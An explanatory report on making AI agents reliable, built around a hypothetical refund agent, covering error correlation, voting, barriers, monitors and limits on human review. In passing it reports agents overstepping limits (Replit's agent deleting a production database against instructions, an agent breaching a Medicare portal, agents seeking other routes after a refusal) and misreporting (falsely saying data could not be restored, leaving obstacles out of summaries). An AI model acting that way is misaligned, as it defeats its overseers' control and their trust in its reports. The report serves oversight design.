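Using different programs or models might make the errors less alike. Engineers tried this with ordinary software in N-version programming, where separate teams each write a program from the same specification and a vote decides the output. Knight and Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs that students at two universities had written from one specification for a missile-defence system. Across a million random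 tests, the programs were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and about two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. If the errors had been independent, however, the average group would have failed less than once.

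Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. If every model misinterprets the same ambiguous passage, more votes won't correct the error, so the retailer might gain more from rewriting an unclear refund policy than from adding another model.

Voting among several programs improves reliability more when the programs come from different models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected programs for 224 problems from twelve models, in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent errors would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the share fell below 30%. Changing the language or the prompt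 made much less difference than changing the model.

Models that answer directly also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on several sets of questions and found that pairs of models often chose the same wrong answer, especially when both were accurate overall. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. Buying models from two suppliers is therefore weak evidence that their mistakes are independent.

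A majority vote can even be less accurate than one of the models voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote can't identify which model is right.

Two copies of the same model are the weakest combination. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same small Mistral model, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks on which at least one failed. This may be partly because the second agent inherited the first one's mistakes. But the link between their failures weakened significantly when the second agent used a different model, so the shared model seems to be part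 of the cause. Choosing the second model from a different company brought no further improvement.

The software that counts the votes can fail too. If it fails with probability v, then

P(system fails) = v + (1 − v) × P(majority wrong)

Adding voters cannot reduce the result below v. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models read official web pages listing the hazards of nine substances, with ten runs per substance. The best model made no mistakes, and the other two made 7 and 30. Voting corrected 36 of these 37 errors. In the remaining case, a server error had removed one model's answer and one of the other two models left out a hazard, so there was no majority to correct the mistake.

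Nine substances are too few to show whether the vote or the best model is more reliable. The comparison is still the right one for a buyer, because a retailer that decides against voting would presumably use its best model rather than an average one.

### A million steps without an error

Voting has worked extremely well on at least one task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that uses voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made every one correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model.

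Each call to the model produced a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no earlier history. The software collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It threw away answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because those were more likely to be wrong.

If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, a required lead of k votes gives

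P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

Suppose the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong, which is about the rate Meyerson and colleagues report for short answers. Without voting, it would almost certainly make a mistake within the first 5,000 moves. If the chosen move had to lead by two votes, the model would have a 35% chance of completing the puzzle, and a lead of three would raise that to 99.9%.

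Several features of the puzzle made this possible. The researchers knew in advance how to divide it into steps, and they put a correct strategy in every prompt. The position fits in a few lines, so the model never needs the history. Each move has exactly one right answer, so software can count identical answers as votes. Wrong answers also do no harm, because nothing moves until the vote is over.

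Above all, the model was usually right on every move. Even here, its errors were not fully independent. One move needed 18 rounds of voting, and the first two answers to a move were both wrong more often than chance would explain. Discarding suspicious answers reduced these shared errors.

Meyerson and colleagues have extended the method only in preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, and nobody seems to have published an error-free run of similar length on a less regular task. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried a similar method on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places. OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few hard moves, so voting settled on the wrong answer. The method failed with more than 11 pieces on each side, even though solving the puzzle with 12 takes only 168 moves.

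Pushkin and Abbé reached 13 pieces by having the model plan eight moves ahead and comparing overlapping plans. They also found that different models struggled with different moves, so a mix of models might do better. They didn't use MAKER's filter for suspicious answers, but it isn't clear that the filter would catch an error that looks normal.

Some of the refund agent's work resembles a move in the Towers of Hanoi. Finding the order number in a message has one right answer, so three copies could vote on it. Voting would help less in deciding whether a customer's description of a damaged kettle justifies a refund, because all three copies might misread the policy in the same way. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the Towers of Hanoi without a language model, and ordinary programs can also handle many steps in a refund.

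### Barriers outside the model

A barrier is most useful when it doesn't depend on the model being right. For the refund agent, the retailer could use six kinds:

| Barrier | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for fixed rules | Ordinary software calculates the amount and converts the currency | The agent selects the wrong item |
| Check of the final state | Software confirms a single payment to the right account before closing the case | The records themselves are wrong |
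| Spending limits | At most £200 a payment and £20,000 a day | Many small errors stay under the limits |
| Narrow permissions | The agent can open only the logged-in customer's account | Two people share the account |
| Reversible actions | Payments wait 24 hours before leaving the bank | Nobody notices the error in time |
| Safe stopping | Cases go to employees when payments look abnormal | Errors before the stop have already taken effect |

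Fixed code can prevent more failures than majority voting, at lower cost. If all the errors on foreign-currency orders come from the currency conversion, a few lines of ordinary code would remove 550 of the 1,000 failures a year. The majority vote removed 400 and tripled the computing cost. The code could also contain a mistake, but engineers can inspect it and test it on every currency the retailer accepts.

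Limits cap the loss from errors, though they don't make errors rarer. If the average refund is £40, the agent normally pays out about £11,000 a day. If it misread a policy, it could empty the account overnight. A daily limit of £20,000, enforced by the payment system, would cap the loss at £20,000 a day.

No single check can cover everything, because the necessary information arrives at different times. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents need separate checks before they observe the world, after they observe it and while they act. The third layer mainly concerns robots, whose movements need constant correction, but the retailer's software also has to check different things at different times. It can't check an amount until it has the order, or confirm that the bank paid only once until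 the bank has paid.

The agent must also be unable to remove its own restrictions. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority like that of an untrusted account on the system. The cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives similar advice in *Predictable task execution*, and warns that companies often grant broad permissions for convenience when they first deploy an agent. AWS has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells tools for restricting permissions, but the warning fits the best-known accident involving an agent.

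In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his production database, which held real business records. He had told it to make no changes during a code freeze. The agent also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

No permission limit enforced the instruction to change nothing. It was only text for the model to read, and the agent's access rights still allowed it to delete live data. If the agent had been able to change only a test copy, the same wrong command would have done little harm. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and production databases. Lemkin did have one working safeguard, the ability to roll the database back to an earlier state, but he nearly didn't use it because he relied on the agent to tell him whether recovery was possible.

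### When a check finds something wrong

A system that detects a problem also needs a safe response. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) distinguishes three: stopping safely, switching to a backup, and continuing with reduced functions. The refund agent could stop issuing refunds, pass its cases to a simpler program that handles only full refunds, or continue issuing only refunds below £20.

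Yang and Wang tested a monitor on a simulated car's pedestrian detector. The monitor's main rule was that the detector had to recognise any pedestrian within 30 metres with high confidence in at least 90% of video frames. In 100 difficult drives, the detector failed 31 times without any error message, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In the other two, the detector confidently classified a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue, and no rule covered that mistake. With only 31 failures to judge from, the monitor's true miss rate could be as high as 19% at 95% confidence.

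The monitor also raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives, which matters almost as much as catching failures. A check that wrongly blocked 2% of the retailer's cases would delay 2,000 customers a year, and managers would be tempted to switch it off.

How much a check helps also depends on whether it can block an action or only warn the agent. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, November 2026) examines tools that return a plausible wrong result with no error message. For example, a database asked for records that meet two conditions may ignore one of them. Of the 15 public research databases in the study, 11 failed silently in response to at least one plausible mistake.

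For their main experiment, they built a catalogue of 400 records with known answers and made it fail in six ways. Agents had to count the records that met two or three conditions. The automatic check relied on simple arithmetic, which a retailer could apply to its own orders:

refunded orders in March + orders in March not refunded = all orders in March

If the database ignores the word "refunded", the two sides don't match. Seven models with downloadable weights then worked under different arrangements:

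| Arrangement | Wrong answers when the database failed silently |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| Another language model saw the check's results and advised the agent | 71.2% |
| The check warned the agent | 70.1% |
| The check warned the agent, which could answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| The other model saw the results and could block the answer | 6.1% |
| The check withheld the number automatically | 1.7% |

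The agents often mentioned the warning and then reported the number anyway. Letting them give no answer greatly reduced wrong answers on average, but the rate still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. When the software withheld the number, no model answered wrongly more than 4% of the time. For three newer OpenAI models, withholding the number reduced wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%.

These results are strong evidence for blocking, but correct answers under these faults fell from 16.4% to 2.4% because the software usually ended with "cannot be determined". Accuracy on tasks without faults stayed at 84.9%. A retailer's employees would have to handle the blocked cases themselves, though that is usually better than a wrong payment.

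The check was also much weaker against faults that its designers hadn't planned for. On six new kinds of fault, it reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. All the remaining errors occurred when the arithmetic still balanced. In a separate test on a retail order system, wrong answers fell from 78.6% to 11.0%.

Dip and colleagues also tried repairing wrong results automatically. On the new faults, the repairs produced 49 wrong answers that the software had marked as verified. Sending every request twice did little against persistent faults, and it led agents to repeat a booking, payment or message more than twice per run on average. Such repeats are another reason for the payment system to reject a second refund for the same item.

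### Two barriers against disclosure

The retailer allows at most one disclosure of another customer's data per million cases, a rate too low to confirm by testing the agent alone. Suppose the retailer adds two barriers. The database opens only the logged-in customer's account, and a separate program blocks any note containing an address that isn't on that account. Each barrier misses one in 1,000 attempted disclosures.

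If the misses are independent, both barriers fail once in a million attempts. The retailer would then meet its limit even if the agent made this mistake every time. But both barriers rely on the same customer records. If an employee has merged the records of two people with the same name, the database will open the merged account, and the other program will find the stranger's address on it and let the note through.

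Engineers describe this with the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures whose cause also makes the other components fail. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default model of common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508. If each barrier misses a share m of attempts, then

P(both miss) = βm + ((1 − β)m)²

If two barriers each miss 1 in 1,000 errors, and a tenth of those misses have a cause that defeats both barriers, about 1 error in 10,000 gets past both. That is a hundred times the rate expected if the misses were independent. Misses with separate causes contribute less than one in a million to the total, so adding a third barrier with the same weakness would reduce the risk by less than 1%.

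The agent then has to provide the rest of the protection by making the mistake less often:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both barriers miss | Cases in which the agent may attempt a disclosure | Clean tests of the agent needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | All | None |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 9% | About 32 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | About 300 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |

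Even in the last row, the agent needs only a thousandth of the three million tests required without barriers. However, the calculation again multiplies probabilities, which assumes that the agent and its barriers fail independently, and they may share a weakness. For example, a merged record would mislead the agent and both barriers. If one case in 100,000 involved such a record and the agent read out the wrong address each time, disclosures would be ten times the limit, however well each barrier had performed in its own tests.

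The retailer can't show by testing that its two barriers fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, point out that experiments can't justify that assumption when failure rates are extremely low. To show directly that both barriers miss the same attempt only once in a million, the retailer would need three million attempted disclosures with no joint miss.

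The retailer can more easily test a weaker claim, that the database and the other program rarely miss the same disclosure. It can send 30,000 artificial disclosures through both barriers together. If none gets past both, their joint miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, without assuming that the barriers fail independently. These tests are cheap because they don't use a language model. Combined with 300 tests of the agent without a failure, they would support the disclosure limit at about 90% confidence, since either bound could be wrong. This holds only if the artificial cases resemble real ones and include merged records and shared accounts.

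Bhardwaj and colleagues make a similar case for measuring components together. Without data on how components fail together, the guaranteed minimum success rate for the whole system can be as low as zero. For one four-stage system, additional joint measurements raised the guaranteed rate from 25% to 41%. They also warn against replacing such measurements with a standard statistical model of dependence, because if the model is wrong, more data only makes the retailer more certain of the wrong answer.

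### When a barrier deserves credit

Until the retailer has tested a barrier, it should assume in its calculations that the barrier catches nothing. It should first check that the agent can't get around the barrier. An engineer can log in with the agent's access rights and try to open another customer's account, pay £10,000 or change the daily limit. If any of these attempts works, the barrier is only an instruction that the agent may fail to follow.

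The retailer then needs to estimate how many good cases the barrier blocks and find an upper bound on the share of failures it misses. The retailer can get the bound by planting realistic errors, as with the oracle. The planted errors should be varied, because the bound doesn't cover kinds of error that nobody thought of, such as the pedestrian labelled as a statue.

The tests should include times when the barrier isn't working. In the chemical-hazard study, the vote's only wrong result came after one model's answer had gone missing. If the program that checks outgoing notes crashes, the retailer's system should hold the notes until the program restarts. Engineers should switch the program off in a test environment to confirm this.

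If the retailer adds a second barrier against the same failure, it also has to check whether both barriers could fail because they share customer records, a written rule, a model, a supplier or a software update. A good second barrier against wrong payments might compare each refund with the bank's record of the original purchase instead of the retailer's own database. If nobody can show that two barriers differ in these ways, the retailer should count them as one.

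A barrier's credit, like the agent's own test results, should expire when something relevant changes. A new type of customer account could make a sound permission rule incomplete, or an engineer might widen the agent's access to solve an urgent problem and forget to restore the limit. Every week, the retailer can plant a few errors in the live system, using payments to test accounts it owns, to check whether the barriers still catch them. It should also test the employees who review blocked cases this way, because they are a barrier too.

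## How many errors can a human supervisor be expected to catch?

Employees who review the refund agent's work are a barrier too, and their effect is easy to calculate. If the agent gets a share p of cases wrong and the reviewers catch a share c of those errors, the share still wrong afterwards is

p × (1 − c)

If the model makes errors in 2% of requests and reviewers catch 70% of them, 0.6% of requests would still contain an error. In 100,000 requests a year, 600 errors would get through instead of 2,000, which is still more than the 500 wrong amounts the retailer permits. Checking every request for two minutes would take the reviewers about 3,300 hours a year, the work of two full-time employees.

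If their time costs £20 an hour, the retailer pays about £67,000 a year to catch 1,400 errors, or £48 each. That is more than the £25 an error costs the retailer, but less than the £75 it costs the retailer and the customer together. These results depend heavily on the assumed 70% catch rate. In the experiments described below, reviewers of AI output caught between 14% and just over half of the errors.

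### Before, during or after the payment

A person can step in at several points. Someone who steps in later usually has more information but can undo less.

| Form of oversight | What the person must see | Time available | Can the action still be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The proposed payment, the order, earlier refunds and the policy | As long as the customer will wait | Yes, because nothing has happened yet |
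| Review of selected cases | The same, plus the reason for selecting the case | Hours, if the payment system holds the money | Yes, until the system releases the payment |
| Live monitoring with power to stop | Payments per hour, average amount and unusual patterns | Minutes | Only payments that haven't gone out |
| Audit afterwards | The full record of the case | Days or weeks | Rarely, but engineers can repair the cause |

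Having a person approve each action protects customers best if the reviewer is attentive, but the agent then no longer works autonomously. Live monitoring can't stop a single wrong refund, because the payment goes through in seconds. It works better against a run of errors, since a supervisor who sees the average refund jump from £40 to £90 can stop the agent the same afternoon. The retailer's weekly recheck of 100 random cases is an audit, and mainly measures how often the agent fails.

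People also oversee agents before the agents start work. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers restrict agents in advance and plan tasks with them, as well as watching them work and reviewing the results. People may pay the most attention during planning. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of Claude Code's proposed plans, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a particular action.

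### Why better agents get less scrutiny

A reviewer who finds an error in every tenth case has a reason to keep looking. One who finds an error in every 500th case has much less reason, and may sensibly stop. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the cost of missed errors. If finding an error takes t minutes on average, a missed error costs L minutes and correcting a caught one costs R minutes, the best checking time per case is

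t × ln(p / p₀), where p₀ = t / (L − R)

Checking is not worthwhile when the error rate is below p₀. This calculation assumes that a supervisor finds the same share of the remaining errors in each extra minute of checking.

For the refund agent, suppose again that two minutes of checking finds 70% of errors, so t is about 1.7 minutes. A missed error costs £75, or 225 minutes of the reviewer's time, and correcting a caught one takes five minutes. The threshold p₀ is then about 0.76%:

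| Agent's error rate | Best checking time per case | Share of errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3 minutes | 92% | 0.76% |
| 2% | 1.6 minutes | 62% | 0.76% |
| 1% | 28 seconds | 24% | 0.76% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

The catch rate falls from 92% to zero even though the reviewer acts sensibly throughout. When the agent's error rate is between 10% and 1%, improving the agent saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that reach customers. A retailer that switched to an agent with a 1% error rate and assumed the reviewer would still miss only 8% of errors would expect 80 errors a year to reach customers, but the actual number would be about 760.

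The result also depends on whose losses the reviewer counts. If they count only the retailer's £25 loss from each missed error, the threshold rises to 2.4%, and they wouldn't check an agent with a 2% error rate at all. A reviewer who counted the full £75 but believed that the agent erred a tenth as often as it does wouldn't check it either.

Lijo tested the effect of misplaced trust on a language model that checked nine figures in each business brief against company filings. When its instructions understated the error rate by a factor of ten, the model checked seven fewer figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they gave the true rate. The experiment involved no people, and the model switched between checking and not checking instead of gradually adjusting how much it checked.

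People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even when checking less carefully would save them no time. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have observed it in radiology and airport baggage screening. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1% of those images, although they knew the proportion in advance.

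Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. In the same condition, a majority vote among seven students missed more cancerous cells than the average student did. Voting similarly made the refund agent slightly worse on foreign-currency orders.

Checking refunds differs from sorting images because a reviewer can compare the amount with the order. But the refund agent's errors are one-fifth as common as the cancerous cells. If reviewers missed half of the errors, about 1,000 a year would remain.

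### What reviewers of AI output miss

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one of the coding agent's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

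The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, a decline from 17% to 5% within a session is hard to dismiss, and a refund reviewer could easily handle 50 cases in a morning.

Errors are harder to see when the work looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests didn't reveal. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of the 71 cases with usable results.

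Participants seldom suspected that they had missed something, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. Time spent was a much better indicator of success than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. Beginners fixed the defect in 17% of cases and advanced programmers in 57%, but frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference.

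A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with failing tests. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

A clearer display doesn't necessarily help either. In the last of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. Half of its answers were wrong. One display listed the agent's steps, and the other also showed the task's requirements, the agent's assumptions and links to the evidence.

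Going by the published averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. They worked slightly faster with the new display, but when they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the other display. The green tick marks beside completed requirements may have contributed to this higher confidence, because they also appeared when the agent had wrongly classified a requirement as met.

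Doctors also miss errors in familiar work. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians sent 35% to 45% of these unedited, according to epocrates. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that they caught about a quarter to a third of the errors.

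| Reviewers | How common the errors were | Share caught | Errors left if the refund agent made 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One dangerous command per session | 14% | About 1,730 |
| Physicians in Biro's study | 4 of 18 drafts | About 25% to 33% | About 1,330 to 1,500 |
| Programmers in Dissanayake's study | 2 hidden defects in 6 tasks | 39% | About 1,210 |
| Technology employees in Grunde-McLaughlin's last study | Half of the answers | 54% | About 920 |

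The catch rate is higher where errors are more common, which is consistent with the prevalence effect, but the tasks differ so much that this could be a coincidence. None of the four groups caught as many as 70% of the errors, and three of them encountered errors far more often than someone supervising the refund agent would.

### How strong is automation bias?

Reviewers can also abandon a correct judgement because a machine's output contradicts it, which is one form of automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

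Other experiments find much smaller effects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports automation bias in 9.0% of relevant decisions by members of the public and 3.9% by cadets at West Point, the US military academy. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists abandoned a correct assessment after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 cases, or about 7%, and corrected a mistake after good advice in 29. The 7% is a share of all cases, including those with good advice, so it can't be compared with the radiologists' results.

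Motivation probably explains part of the difference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four others. All four used experts doing tasks from their own work, while several of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work. If approving a refund takes one click and rejecting it requires a written explanation, the retailer should expect too many approvals.

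### Approval as a habit

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. That rate proves little by itself, because most requests are safe. Users' settings are more informative. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules to approve some commands automatically, and most of those rules in practice allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

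*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than growing trust. If a retailer's reviewers approve 99% of refunds, the approval rate alone doesn't show whether the agent is very good or the reviewers have stopped reading.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. A reviewer who sees only "Refund £400 to customer 48213?" has similarly little information to judge the request.

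A user's refusal also has to stop the agent, but agents often respond by looking for another way to reach the same goal. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, watched the agent continue by a different route, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. The retailer's payment system should therefore record a refusal and block any other refund for that item until an employee lifts the block.

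An automatic check can replace some approvals. Anthropic's check alone would have blocked 89.0% of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Adding its testers' decisions would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%, because the testers caught only six commands that the check had allowed. A reviewer whose misses were independent of the check's would have caught about 16, so the testers seem to have missed mostly the same commands as the check. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the check blocked in this experiment, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

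### Sending only doubtful cases to people

If the agent could identify its doubtful cases, employees could review those and ignore the rest. Suppose the retailer sends them the 10,000 cases in which the agent is least confident, which cuts the review from 3,300 hours a year to about 330. The agent makes 2,000 errors, and employees catch 70% of those they see:

| How well confidence separates right from wrong | Errors among the cases reviewed | Errors caught | Errors left |
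|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 2,000 | 1,400 | 600 |
| Discrimination of 0.72, as GPT-5.5 achieved on airline tasks | About 630 | About 440 | About 1,560 |
| Not at all | 200 | 140 | 1,860 |

The middle row assumes that the confidence ratings for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width. Good separation may also help reviewers catch a larger share of the errors they see, because the prevalence effect should be weaker when one reviewed case in five is wrong, as in the top row, than when one in 50 is, as in the bottom row.

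Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can therefore need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. At the refund agent's volume, that difference would be 9,600 cases, or about 320 hours of review, a year.

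Routing works worst for failures that the agent repeats consistently and doesn't detect. If it always converts a currency wrongly but reports high confidence in the result, none of those cases will reach an employee. A separate detector can have the same gap. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews in the American food-assistance programme, where some kinds of error never trigger a flag. Even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to their target. Adding ordinary review, which also covers unflagged cases, raised that number to 27.

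The retailer should likewise send employees a random sample of confident cases along with the doubtful ones. The sample also shows whether the routing works. If the confident cases are wrong nearly as often as the doubtful ones, the retailer is paying for a queue little better than a random selection.

### Can oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies legitimise flawed algorithms by letting officials point to a person who is supposedly in control. That person then gets blamed when something goes wrong. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it.

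The refund agent, for example, makes 2,000 errors a year against a limit of 500, so a manager would have to reject it. If the manager adds a reviewer and assumes, without measuring, that the reviewer will catch 75% of the errors, the agent just meets the limit and the retailer deploys it. If the reviewer actually catches 39%, as the programmers did, 1,220 errors a year will reach customers.

Some forms of oversight help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. In three of the cases, the recommendations contained serious deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a red, amber or green signal for each case, generated by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic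 reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for people who check whether court claims against absent defendants meet the legal requirements. Reviewers with the tool were 6% more accurate and over 25% faster. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a model's responses. They usually noticed these fabrications, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall when they had the model's help.

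Feedback can also counter the prevalence effect. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling app, in which 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Some users received feedback on a set of images in which 20% were also cancerous, and others on a set in which half were. The second group missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. For refunds, extra false alarms would delay some valid payments, which is usually less harmful than paying invalid ones.

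These experiments are the kind of evidence Green asks for, so they don't refute him, but they weaken the more pessimistic conclusion that people can't supervise such systems at all. His objection applies fully to a rule that only requires a person to be present, and much less to one that requires a measured catch rate.

### Delay and silence

Supervisors can't correct errors they don't know about. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune. The tip ended up in spam and seems to have done little damage, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

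Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026 and that the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor. In both cases the late report was a separate failure, because the people affected could not limit the damage in the meantime. If a new fault made 2% of refunds wrong and nobody noticed for two months, the retailer would pay about 330 refunds incorrectly.

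An agent's report on its own work can also leave out problems. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that the models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that extra instructions in its coding agent substantially reduced these omissions.

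An omission in an agent's summary is worse for a reviewer than an awkward sentence, because a summary that leaves out a problem looks like the summary of a normal case. Suppose the refund agent can't open a customer's purchase record, guesses the price and writes "refund completed". The reviewer needs to see the failed lookup, and should get it from the retailer's logs instead of the agent's note.

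### Are companies keeping people involved?

Some companies appear to have become more cautious. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports a survey by the technology publication VentureBeat. Among respondents at organisations with autonomous agents, the share who said they allowed some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

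The August figure combines 32% who already allowed such changes with 24% who were working towards it. The two surveys used separate groups of readers and panel members who chose to take part. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with agents, and even a random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The August group also included more people with the final say on purchases, although the share fell among them too, from 88% to 61%. The surveys are therefore evidence of a shift among these respondents, but they don't provide a reliable estimate for companies in general or show what caused the shift.

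Respondents had some reason for caution, since 61% of those whose organisations test before release said an agent or language-model feature had passed internal tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year. Human approval would help only if reviewers could spot problems the tests had missed.

### What an oversight requirement should specify

Since Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no catch rate, a retailer that wants to count human review as a safeguard has to write its own requirement. Pan and colleagues suggest specifying when an agent must stop or ask for help and which actions need human confirmation. The experiments point to several further items:

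| Item | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Failures to catch | Wrong amounts and wrong recipients, but not clumsy notes |
| Information | The order, earlier refunds, the policy and any failed lookups, taken from the retailer's own systems |
| Time and workload | Two minutes a case, and a change of task after 50 cases |
| Minimum catch rate | 75%, measured with planted errors |
| Wrongly blocked refunds | At most 1% of valid claims |
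| Authority | Any reviewer can hold a payment or stop the agent without asking a manager |
| Absence | Payments wait when no reviewer is available |
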